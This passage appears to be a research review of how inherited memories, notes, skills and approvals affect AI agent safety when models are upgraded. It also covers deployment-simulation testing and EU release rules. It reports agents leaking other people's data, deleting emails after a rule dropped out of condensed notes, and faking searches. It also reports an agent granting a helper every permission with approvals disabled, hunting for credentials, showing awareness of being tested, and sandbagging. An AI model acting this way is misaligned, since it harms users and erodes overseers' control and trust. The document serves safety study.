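Al-Tawaha and colleagues studied whether ordinary memories become riskier as they accumulate. They first gave the same emails, in the same order, to office assistants with and without memory, and counted unsafe replies, such as ones that leaked private information or made promises the assistant had no authority to make. The assistants with memory gave more of these replies, but the running totals couldn't show whether the risk grew with the memory, because the emails were changing too. One mailbox held 1,867 emails from the energy company Enron, sent between January 2000 and August 2001. As the company neared collapse, the emails became more frequent and more sensitive, and the total rose even for the assistant without memory.

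The researchers then switched to a fixed set of 40 test emails. They took a read-only snapshot of the memory after every 200 emails and ran the same test set against each snapshot, so only the memory differed between tests. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the same model's reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content could have come from the retrieved memories.

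The experiments tested eight memory designs on the Enron mailboxes and on two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. On the invented streams, designs that keep a lot and search widely reached memory-induced violation rates of roughly 30% to 50%, while a design that keeps only the latest messages mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. On the Enron emails, the rates were about 5% to 15%. Shuffling the emails changed some of the rates but left the upward trend, so the memory's contents mattered more than their order of arrival.

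In a typical failure, the medical assistant has stored notes about one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart problems. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the search finds those notes because they are relevant, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply.

These rates come from a stress test, so they don't estimate how often real assistants fail. The researchers chose probes that had already made at least one memory design fail in a pilot. Randomly chosen emails showed the same rise, but at lower rates. The AI judge also overcounted violations. People who checked 855 pairs of replies agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory, though they found none that it had missed.

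Some of the judge's mistakes may have been more likely with larger memories, although Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that mistakes were equally likely at every memory size and so couldn't have created the trend. In 26 of the 159 disagreements, the judge mistook a person's own information for someone else's, which is more likely when the memory contains more about that person. But the human labels still support the basic finding, since people judged 83 of the 855 replies without memory to be unsafe, compared with 177 of those with memory.

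In a separate experiment, the researchers tested developer agents on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, using Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The agent saved a note on how to do a routine job, such as checking that a service is running, and later had to do the job again. The researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless developer conversations to its memory and checked whether it exposed passwords they had put in its files. Across 20 such jobs, exposure became more common as the memory grew in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. Exposure rose fastest with Haiku and slowest with Opus. GPT-5.4 reached 10% on one platform and 30% on the other, a difference of only about four jobs. No agent pointed out the problem. This experiment had no equal-length control, so some of the effect may come from the length of the added text.

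### Limits that disappear from condensed notes

Goyal and Ray found that free-form notes often lose facts when a model writes them. Notes can also lose limits on the agent's behavior. *Lost in Context Compaction* describes a user who asks an agent to suggest emails to delete and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent later condenses the conversation into a summary that omits this limit and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user tells it to continue, it deletes ten emails.

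Summaries commonly seem to lose users' constraints. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that summaries kept an average of only 17% of them on the tests from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) asked models to keep every safety rule word for word and still found losses in every model family it tested. Copying the constraints into a separate list before summarizing preserves most of them.

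These studies condensed conversations that were still in progress, but agents that write long-term memories rewrite their records in a similar way. An upgrade could also expose a loss that nobody had noticed. If the records lost an instruction to ask before deleting things, but the old model was cautious and asked anyway, the loss would make no difference until a bolder model took over.

An agent can break a rule because the rule was lost from its notes, or ignore one that is still there. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes these cases by running the same task with the rule present, condensed, absent, or kept in a protected place. If the new model breaks the rule only after it has been condensed, the summary is the problem. If the model breaks the rule even when its notes contain the full text, better notes won't help much.

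Condensing can also keep a claim but lose its source. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, give the example of a third party who reports that the user lives in Seattle. The agent stores only "The user lives in Seattle," so it later updates the user's profile as if the user had asked for it. They tested seven models with seven ways of writing memories, each on 350 claims that the user had never endorsed. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims became facts or instructions that seemed to come from the user, and the remaining combination kept none of the claims. On average, the memories gave 17.8% of the claims too much authority, kept 8.2% with their source intact and left out the rest.

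### What changes when a new model reads the notes

A new model may trust old notes more, or less, than its predecessor did. The best evidence comes from giving different models identical notes, as Zhan and colleagues did in a second experiment. The table shows how often each model took an action the user had not authorized. The labels in the last column state what each memory may be used for.

| Model | Source missing | Source mentioned | Source mentioned and labeled |
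|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.3% | 50.6% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.3% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.0% | 48.3% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.6% | 42.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 46.6% | 40.9% | 1.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.0% | 37.7% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 38.6% | 22.6% | 1.7% |

When a note's source is mentioned, moving from DeepSeek V4-Pro to GPT-5.5 would raise the rate of unauthorized actions from 22.6% to 40.6%. GPT-5.5 also completed more of the actions that the user had authorized (56.9% compared with 42.9%), so it seems to act on notes more readily in general. Moving from GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.5 would lower the rate of unauthorized actions, especially with labels. These results show that the same notes can be riskier with one model than with another, but the researchers supplied the notes themselves, so they didn't test memories that one model wrote and another inherited.

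The 40 cases with tempting precedents suggest the same thing, since none of the seven models had written the memories. GPT-5 was consistently the least likely to follow a bad precedent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most likely, despite being a strong model.

A new model may also act on a saved instruction that its predecessor ignored. For example, a note might tell a coding agent to publish small fixes without waiting for review, and nobody removed it because the old model always waited anyway. This is plausible because Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to standing instructions, but Anthropic reported that as advice about prompts, not as the result of a safety test. The clearest test across a change of model used deliberately planted memories. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that an otherwise well-behaved agent can act on harmful goals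 left by a misaligned predecessor, even if the successor is more capable. Ordinary notes may not have the same effect.

Inherited personas raise a similar problem. If an old assistant warned about everything, a user might have told it to be fearless and stop adding warnings. A new model that already gives fewer warnings might follow that instruction and leave out one that matters. It might also play the role more fully and take risks on the user's behalf. Neither effect has direct experimental support here. A persona that asks for patience or caution could also make the new model safer.

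### Old approvals

Some approvals exist only as text in the agent's memory, and the model has to work out whether they still apply. In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' examples, a student reports a grade and asks the registrar's assistant to confirm a course waiver. The memory contains an earlier approval, including a class time and a registration deadline. The assistant tells the student that the waiver is fully approved, repeats the old details, and says it has updated the student's records. This shows that agents can treat old approvals as current, but it doesn't show whether upgrades make that more likely, because the model was the same throughout.

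Other approvals are settings in the harness. After a user clicks "allow," the harness may stop asking about similar commands, whichever model issues them. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that several of the eight coding agents they examined, including OpenAI's Codex, can keep such approvals for later tasks and sessions. A user who allowed a cautious model to run a type of command may have allowed its successor to run it too. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to let them expire or to withdraw them as circumstances change.

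In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose that every approval come with two limits the agent can't change: a ceiling on what the agent may ever do under that approval, and a list of changes after which the approval remains valid. If a switch to another company's model isn't on the list, the harness suspends the approval before the next protected action, even if that action is well below the ceiling. An agent that performs well can earn more freedom under the ceiling but can't raise it.

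*Anumati* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which one agent agrees to another's rules and a new model then replaces the one that agreed. The new model might interpret a ban on "aggregation" of data differently. *Anumati* would record a fingerprint of the model, its tools and its settings with each agreement, so that a change could trigger a new request for consent. Both proposals are designs, without experiments on how real models behave after a swap. If people are asked again after every small update, they may start approving requests without reading them.

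### When an empty memory is less safe

Removing inherited state also removes the user's limits and corrections. An agent's memory may hold the only record of a rule such as never emailing clients without approval. If the user clears that memory as a precaution, the new model could send an email that the old model would have held for approval.

Stored refusals can also limit unsafe behavior. Zhao and colleagues gave agents a mix of harmless and harmful tasks and controlled what the agents saved from the harmful ones. Saving refusals largely prevented the rise in unsafe behavior, even when the memory also contained examples of carrying out harmful tasks. But the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks because they refused too often.

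Some direct evidence suggests that useful caution can pass between models. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) moved memories about handling unanswerable questions from one model to another. The receiving model often did better than with no memory, though in several cases not as well as with its own memories. Moving the memories to a different set of questions caused more trouble than moving them to a different model. These results concern honesty about whether a question can be answered, so they may not extend to caution about deleting files or spending money.

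The usual way of counting violations can hide these benefits. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' main measure counts a case only if memory turned a safe reply into an unsafe one, so preventing an unsafe reply doesn't lower the rate. Comparing the total number of unsafe replies with and without memory accounts for both effects. In that study, memory still caused more unsafe replies than it prevented, according to the human labels.

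Developers can also reduce the harm without emptying the memory. Shao and colleagues added a sentence telling the coding agent that its memories were for reference only, and the refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Zhan and colleagues got a better result by having a model label each memory with its source. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero in 350 cases. The agent completed about 40% of the authorized tasks with or without the labels, but none of them when it had no memory.

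## How do developers test a new model against existing use before release?

OpenAI tests some new models by having them continue real conversations that users had with an earlier model. The earlier model's replies stay in the conversation, so the new model has to work with text its predecessor wrote, as it would after an upgrade. But each test covers only one response, and the paper describing the method doesn't specify whether the tests include users' saved memories.

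The method is called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep everything up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in an environment that resembles the real product.
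3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior, and have an AI grader count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a budget. The replay keeps GPT-5.2's first two answers and has GPT-5.4 answer the third question. If either of the first two answers includes a false claim that GPT-5.2 had checked a figure, GPT-5.4 inherits that claim and may repeat it.

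Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve harmful content or harmful ways of treating the user, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

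Replay also predicted whether a behavior would become more or less common more accurately than OpenAI's usual tests. Those tests rely on challenging prompts, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a type of harmful content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Across changes of all sizes, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

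The assumption that nothing would change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay gave a better forecast than GPT-5.2's old rate for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better. Replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about. Williams and colleagues improved their method and updated the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before they had looked at the real rates.

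The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay real user conversations with GPT-5.4, so any large difference from real use had to come from the test environment. They also compared how GPT-5.4 behaved when replaying GPT-5.2's conversations and when replaying its own. The environment caused the biggest errors, including most of the error in predicting calculator hacking. Switching between the two models' conversations changed the rate of a behavior by at most a factor of about 2.5.

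That second comparison resembles the own-state baseline, since the same model works once from its predecessor's history and once from its own. The result is fairly reassuring for upgrades between similar models. But the conversations came from different periods, so the differences aren't all due to which model wrote the earlier replies. A conversation also gives the new model much less inherited material than a year of notes would.

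Rates of misbehavior also vary over time under a single model. For a typical behavior, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of it. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations. A snapshot of inherited memory and skills probably goes out of date in the same way.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behavior at that limit would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. New kinds of misbehavior have to be more common before anyone can count on finding them. In the check of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, the threshold was about 1 in 35,000, assuming the search finds anything that appears at least ten times.

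Researchers outside OpenAI can use a weaker version of this method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. They correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. Conversations with much older models are therefore still somewhat useful for predicting a new model's behavior. To test inherited state, outsiders would also need realistic memory stores and skill libraries.

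### Does the replay include saved memories?

Williams and colleagues don't say whether they replayed saved memories or custom instructions. They kept the conversation up to the chosen message, which could mean everything the old model received or only the messages the user could see. They excluded chats with file attachments, so the chat study didn't test how a new model handles files users uploaded.

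The original replies may well have drawn on memory, because the study excluded temporary chats, and in ordinary chats ChatGPT can consult memories if the user has turned them on. Suppose a user whose nut allergy is stored in memory asks for a week of dinners. If the replay leaves out that memory, the new model might suggest a dish with peanuts that it would have avoided in the real product. If an earlier reply in the chat mentions the allergy, the new model would still receive some of the inherited state.

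If the replay did include memories, OpenAI's privacy protections could have altered them. OpenAI automatically removed identifiable information from the conversations before testing, and a memory store is mostly facts about one person.

Developers can partly check whether missing memories matter by replaying a model's own conversations. If GPT-5.4 invents search results equally often in replay and in real use, missing memories probably have little effect on the overall rate. If the rates differ, missing memories may be the cause, but so may other differences, such as web pages that have changed since the original conversation.

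The study also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and OpenAI's API. Companies that use these products may have some of the longest instructions and largest skill libraries.

### Replaying a coding agent's work

Coding agents are harder to replay because they read and change files, run programs and contact other services. One run can involve hundreds of these actions. Letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

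Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own staff. The simulator had access to the original run, so it could return the same result when the new model took the same action. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and it had a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model compared simulated runs with real ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

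This version probably includes more inherited state than the chat version. Williams and colleagues don't mention project instruction files, but the copy of the code should normally contain them. It is less clear what happens to notes and skills that a user keeps elsewhere. If the new model opens a skill that the old model never used and that isn't in the copy, the simulator may have to guess what it contains. The record of the original run is also less helpful when the new model takes a different approach, as it might if it uses old skills better.

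OpenAI has since used this method to compare new models with their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on OpenAI's first GPT-6 model, describes how that model and Sol continued the same internal Codex tasks, with the earlier conversation and workspace in place. Several models had produced the original work. The table counts responses that OpenAI's monitor flagged as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behavior and would strongly object to it.

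| New model | Tasks | Serious flags for the new model | Serious flags for GPT-5.6 Sol | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 34 | 73 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50,319 | 42 | 66 | 36% |

Both models seem better, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because there are so few flags. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69% for Astra and 6% to 57% for GPT-6 Sol. Some behaviors became more common. For example, Astra received more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials.

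In one serious case, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run. In a real deployment, a later model could inherit that helper and its permissions.

These runs test the old and new models with existing state, which fills two of the four basic cells in the upgrade comparison. There are no matching runs without that state, so the results can't show whether the old conversations and files made either model safer or less safe.

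Real histories make a test harder to recognize. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to pick out the tests, the model labeled 5.4% of real chats and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of conventional evaluations. In the Codex replays, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Excluding the tasks where either model showed this awareness didn't remove Astra's advantage.

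Some of the drop in flags could also come from misbehavior that the monitor missed. OpenAI identified misbehavior in these runs by reading the model's reasoning, and it reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehavior than earlier models' did.

### What a single response leaves out

A replay can show how a new model responds to its predecessor's work at one moment, but not what it does with that work over several weeks. For example, a new model might inherit thirty saved procedures and rewrite five of them in the first week. In the second week, it condenses its notes and drops a rule about asking before deleting files. A month later, it deletes something important without asking. Each response might look fine in a replay, because the replay ends before the model's changes affect its later behavior.

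OpenAI simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in its estimates. That suggests one response is enough to estimate how often common problems occur in ordinary chats. It's weaker evidence about agents that save what they learn, because a bad habit can take many rounds to appear, as it did in Shao and colleagues' simulated customer service job. Replaying a single round with a new model could show whether it follows the old agent's habit, but not whether it would develop a bad habit of its own.

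Random sampling can also miss a problem that affects only people with a lot of inherited state. Suppose one conversation in 100 involves a large old skill library, and the new model does something harmful in one of every 5,000 of those. That is one in 500,000 conversations overall, which is below the method's limit. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample conversations where misbehavior is more likely, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. The same approach could work for users with large memory stores or skill libraries.

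People may also give a more capable model different work. OpenAI warns that old conversations may not match how people use a new model after a major change to the product. A team that used its old agent to fix small bugs might ask the new one to redesign the whole program using the same notes and skills, a request that none of the old conversations would contain.

Finally, the forecasts estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. They don't measure what it can do when someone tries hard to misuse it, so a replay can do little to support an inability argument, even with every memory and skill in place. OpenAI presents the method as a supplement to adversarial testing.

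### Which tests give the model earlier material?

The GPT-6 Astra card also includes tests of dots, personal agents that run continuously and have their own cloud computers. Astra powers them. These tests and the other alignment tests in the card start from quite different material:

| Test | What the model starts with | Where the material comes from | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed Codex tasks | An earlier conversation and workspace | OpenAI staff and several models | 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks |
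| Blocked actions | A work task in which a second model has just blocked an action | Prepared for the test | No attempts to get around the block |
| Repeated email attacks | A fresh context for each malicious email | No earlier attacks carried over | No successful attacks in 2,638 attempts |
| Chained tasks | An environment in which the agent has already done several tasks | Mostly the same agent's work | Moderate violations in 8.6% to 19.7% of samples |

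Only the replayed Codex tasks clearly give the new model work that other models left behind. The email attacks are close to a test that starts with no saved state. The chained tasks come closer to testing a model with state it built itself, as Anthropic's Slay the Spire comparison probably did.

In the chained tasks, a dot completes an initial task, five or ten related tasks, and then a final one. The limits on what it may do often change between tasks without the user saying so, and the dot has to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI found no severe violations, but moderate ones, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, rose from 8.6% of samples with five related tasks to 19.7% with ten.

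Longer chains give the agent more chances to make a mistake. If every task carried the same risk, going from seven tasks to twelve would raise the rate from 8.6% to about 14%. The observed rate was higher, so the risk per task may grow as earlier work builds up. That would fit Al-Tawaha and colleagues' results with growing memories. An agent that inherits a year of another model's work would face a much longer chain, and it wouldn't have seen the earlier decisions being made.

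A separate test changed the rules halfway through a single task, for instance by withdrawing a permission. Dots passed 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. This is good evidence that Astra can respond to a change it sees happen, but not that it can notice when an approval in an old note no longer applies.

In several alignment tests, OpenAI also gave Astra a clock, a way to wait and deadlines of up to a simulated year. Longer deadlines made little difference to the results, but they don't by themselves give a model a year's worth of old notes and skills. OpenAI found that Astra used less simulated time when it had a year, so these runs may not have been much like long-term use.

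One test did add information from other conversations. OpenAI tested Astra on the same difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, first without and then with "safety context," which combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. This stored information comes from a safety system, not from the user's own memory store.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known security flaw into a working attack. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it, but no example of a working attack. On OpenAI's internal version, which uses recently disclosed flaws, Astra succeeded in 31.5% of cases and GPT-6 Sol in at most 5.5%. OpenAI judged Sol to be below its Critical level for cybersecurity, which Astra had reached. Giving Sol working scripts that Astra had written for similar flaws might close some of that gap, much as GPT-5.4's skill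 library helped gpt-oss-120b with unfamiliar hospital tasks.

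## Should a release decision rest on tests with inherited state?

A release decision should rest on tests with inherited state when the developer argues that the new model can't do something dangerous, unless other tests have already given the model material at least as useful as what it will inherit. A developer that has worked hard to bring out the model's best performance may learn little more about its abilities from a separate inherited-state test, but without one it would still know little about how the model behaves with the notes people actually have.

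### The argument and its evidence

The case for inherited-state tests runs as follows:

1. An inability argument must cover the system that people will use.
2. That system includes inherited state.
3. State can raise a model's score well above its empty-state score.
4. So a low empty-state score doesn't establish inability on its own.

The conclusion means only that the developer has a gap in its evidence and has to fill it somehow, whether or not the model is dangerous.

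An inability argument has to cover the system in use because its purpose is to justify releasing that system. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, recommends that test conditions reflect real use as far as is practical. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, asks developers to consider the software that a model may foreseeably be built into. A developer could limit its claims to the bare model, but someone would still have to justify releasing the product.

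The documentation for ChatGPT, Claude and Claude Code shows that these systems include inherited state, but not how often that state would help with anything dangerous. A memory store full of recipes and travel plans would be no use to a hacker. The notes of a security team's agent that has spent a year probing the team's own network could be useful, because they may list the network's machines, its weak points and the scripts that worked.

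GPT-5.4's score on unfamiliar hospital tasks rose from 1.7% to 51.7% when it used a weaker model's skills, which is the best evidence that inherited state can greatly raise a score. Other skills and instruction files helped little or not at all, so testers can't assume a large gain on ordinary work, though one is possible.

### Do the gains carry over to dangerous tasks?

None of these experiments measured a dangerous capability both with and without an earlier model's state, so this is the weakest part of the argument. The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose agents carried out harmful tasks more often after learning from harmless ones. But the same model recorded and used the experience, and only part of the increase reflected greater ability.

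There is good reason to expect some carry-over, because the hospital libraries contained procedures the model had tested and facts about an unfamiliar system, and someone breaking into a network needs both.

Inherited state may also help an attacker less than it helped in the hospital tasks. All the hospital tasks in the main experiment used one system, so a fact learned once kept helping. An attacker who moves to a new target can't reuse the old machine names and passwords, though a script for a common flaw might still work. GRASP's gains also largely disappeared when the request format changed or the work was open-ended, and exploring an unknown network may be more like those cases.

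The old model's abilities also limit what its library can contain. If it never managed to break into a well-defended network, the library can't contain a complete working method. But it may contain useful steps that a stronger model could use to succeed. Qwen-3.6-27B, for example, followed document-search steps that the smaller Qwen wrote but couldn't follow.

Carry-over therefore seems most likely when the target stays the same and success is easy to check. Because carry-over can happen, an empty-state score can't settle the question, but adding 50 points to every hacking score would be a mistake.

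### When is strong elicitation enough?

Elicitation means drawing out what a trained model can do, for example with better prompts, more computing time or better tools. A developer might object that, with good elicitation, a strong model will write better skills than any it could inherit. This is often true. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, models did better with their own skills than with those written by the smallest Qwen model in 13 of 19 comparisons.

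Let T be the score at which the developer requires stronger safeguards, E the best score that elicitation produces, and I the best score with any state that a user could plausibly have. There are three cases:

- If E is at or above T, the inability argument has already failed, and the developer doesn't need an inherited-state test to find that out.
- If E is below T and there is good evidence that I is no higher than E, an inherited-state test is redundant for the capability claim.
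- If E is below T but I could be higher than E, the developer needs the test or some other evidence about I.

In the invented hacking example, T is 40%, and model B scored 47% with A's state and 55% with its own. A developer that tested B only with its own state would have found that B could score above T. If B had scored only 38% with its own state, that developer would have missed this.

Inherited state could beat strong elicitation in several ways. It may contain facts that the new model cannot rediscover during a test, such as a password from an old session or the layout of a private network. A more capable model may have written it, as when GPT-6 Sol receives scripts from GPT-6 Astra. Even a weaker model sometimes writes better skills. In 5 of those 19 comparisons, the smallest Qwen's skills beat the skills the model wrote for itself. A new model that deliberately underperforms during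 testing might also write poor skills for itself.

Tests may also give an agent less time to build up memory and skills than real use does. The European Commission's Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, while a company's agent may have collected notes for a year. Agents can narrow this gap during testing by working day and night and in parallel, but some lessons require waiting, such as how a network's defenders react over several months.

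Developers can narrow the gap by treating inherited skills as another elicitation method. The Code's examples of such methods include extra computing time, tools, fine-tuning and scaffolding (the harness). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this list with what developers report doing. Its examples include flexible token limits in hacking tests and up to five attempts at a question in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These give a model more chances, but not a record of what worked for its predecessor. Adding the predecessor's best scripts would often take little effort.

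A release test shouldn't use only inherited state. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who use a prompt poorly suited to a model learn little about what it could do with a better one. The same applies to an old skill library full of workarounds, so if a model scores low with inherited state, evaluators still need to try to elicit its best performance.

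### Why elicitation doesn't settle ordinary behavior

Elicitation is meant to find a model's best performance, which is different from measuring how often an agent emails a client without approval. That rate may depend on whether the old model dropped the rule requiring approval when it condensed its notes. An agent that writes fresh, careful notes during a test might keep the rule and behave perfectly, so the test could miss the problem.

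The Network's guide similarly distinguishes tests that need a model's best performance from tests that need its typical performance. It doesn't cover tests of how a model tends to behave. When a test is meant to measure typical performance, improving the notes beforehand can make the result less accurate, because users won't have the improved notes.

A developer also cannot predict from a model's abilities how it will treat old notes. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 took unauthorized actions more often than DeepSeek V4-Pro when given identical notes, though both were clearly able to take them.

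Conversely, good behavior in ordinary use, such as a Deployment Simulation replay might show, is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, even when the model has real inherited state.

### Can a safety margin cover the difference?

The European Commission's Code already requires a safety margin when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and for how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer could reasonably argue that the margin is meant to cover inherited state.

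Whether this works depends on the size of the margin. With a threshold of 40% and a margin of 20 points, the developer would require stronger safeguards for any model scoring above 20%. Model B would pass with its empty-state score of 18%, although it reaches 47% with A's state. The margin would have to exceed 22 points for B to require stronger safeguards. A margin of 50 points, roughly the gain from the hospital skills, would put the limit below zero, so no model could pass.

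So a developer can't choose a sensible margin without knowing roughly how much inherited state helps on the kind of task being tested. Testing a few models with inherited state could provide an estimate. If the gains on hacking tasks were always below 5 points, a 10-point margin might be enough, and the developer could skip the test for small upgrades. The Code's reference to past accuracy supports setting the margin this way.

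The margin has to cover better prompts and tools that people will invent after the release. Inherited state is there on the first day, so if it uses up the whole margin, nothing remains for those later improvements.

### Whose state should the developer test?

A developer can't test every user's state, but a sample is still useful, just as it is for prompts. If a developer tests 100 randomly chosen states and none causes a certain failure, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of all states would. A sample of that size would reveal a common problem but could easily miss a rare one. A capability test should instead look for the states most likely to help the model, which random sampling would seldom pick.

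In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic accepts that no assessment can cover every situation in which the model will work. It used data from its staff's real work with the model, because that work probably included opportunities for each kind of harm under study. If the staff's agents had notes from earlier models, those data would also have covered some inherited state. Anthropic thought the remaining risk came mainly from changes in use, such as heavy reliance on a harness nobody had tried yet.

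Another objection is that customers should answer for the state they write. This is reasonable for a skill library that a company maintains for its own agent, because the company can read, edit and test the library, while the developer may never have access to it. It is less reasonable for ChatGPT's memories, which OpenAI's own model writes in the background and the user may never have read in full.

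Even when the customer wrote the state, the developer usually decides when to retire the old model and recommends its replacement. The developer also knows more about how the new model differs, and can share this without reading anyone's files, as Anthropic did when it warned that old skills can make Fable 5's output worse. A fair division of the testing would have the developer test the state its own products write, along with typical customer skills and instruction files, and have customers test their own libraries before they switch.

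This division doesn't help with deliberate misuse, because an attacker who has spent a year collecting scripts has no reason to test them responsibly. The Code asks developers to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, so a developer that expects attackers to keep good notes should test the model with notes of similar quality.

Privacy limits which state a developer can use, and removing the personal facts from a memory store may remove what the test is meant to measure. Developers can use state from their own staff, but people at AI companies program far more than most, so their notes are a poor guide to how most people's assistants will behave. Developers can also use state from volunteers, or build it by running the old model through invented histories. Alternatively, a customer can run the test in its own systems and share only the scores.

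### What do the rules say?

The safety chapter of the European Commission's Code covers model updates, tools and expected use in detail, but it doesn't mention user memories or skill libraries. The most relevant passage requires tests to match the way people are expected to use the model, "e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access." To determine the expected use, the developer considers the systems it plans for the model, as well as existing systems that run similar models if it knows of them and can't rule out similar use.

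A coding agent that runs the old model with memory turned on appears to fit this description. But the passage could mean either that the new model only needs a working memory tool during the test, or that the tool must also contain a realistic set of memories. An agent with an empty memory has the same tools as one with a full memory, so a developer could follow the narrower reading and still run only empty-state tests.

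The Code says its provisions should be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. That favors the broader reading when the contents could plausibly make a dangerous task much easier. The purpose also limits what the Code can require. The risks it specifies are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, major cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, so an agent emailing the wrong client would normally fall outside the Code.

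Developers also have to update their risk report to the EU's AI Office if something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Examples of such changes include access to more tools, more computing power and changes in how people use the model or build it into products. A skill library that grows a little every day doesn't clearly match any of these. Developers generally have to provide a new report on their most capable models at least every six months, which would give them a regular chance to check whether the library has changed the risk.

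One exemption lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on a set of quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Testing without inherited state can rank the two models in the wrong order. On Tang and colleagues' web-search tasks, Qwen-3.6-27B scored 5 points below the smaller Qwen when neither used skills, but about 2 points above it when both used the smaller model's skills. These differences are modest and the tasks harmless, but the same reversal on a hacking benchmark could help a model qualify for the exemption even though it is better at hacking once it inherits skills.

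The exemption also requires that the developer know of no difference that points to a material increase in risk, and have no other reasonable grounds to believe there is one. A developer that had seen a large gain from inherited state couldn't honestly claim the exemption, but one that had never checked for such a gain might be able to.

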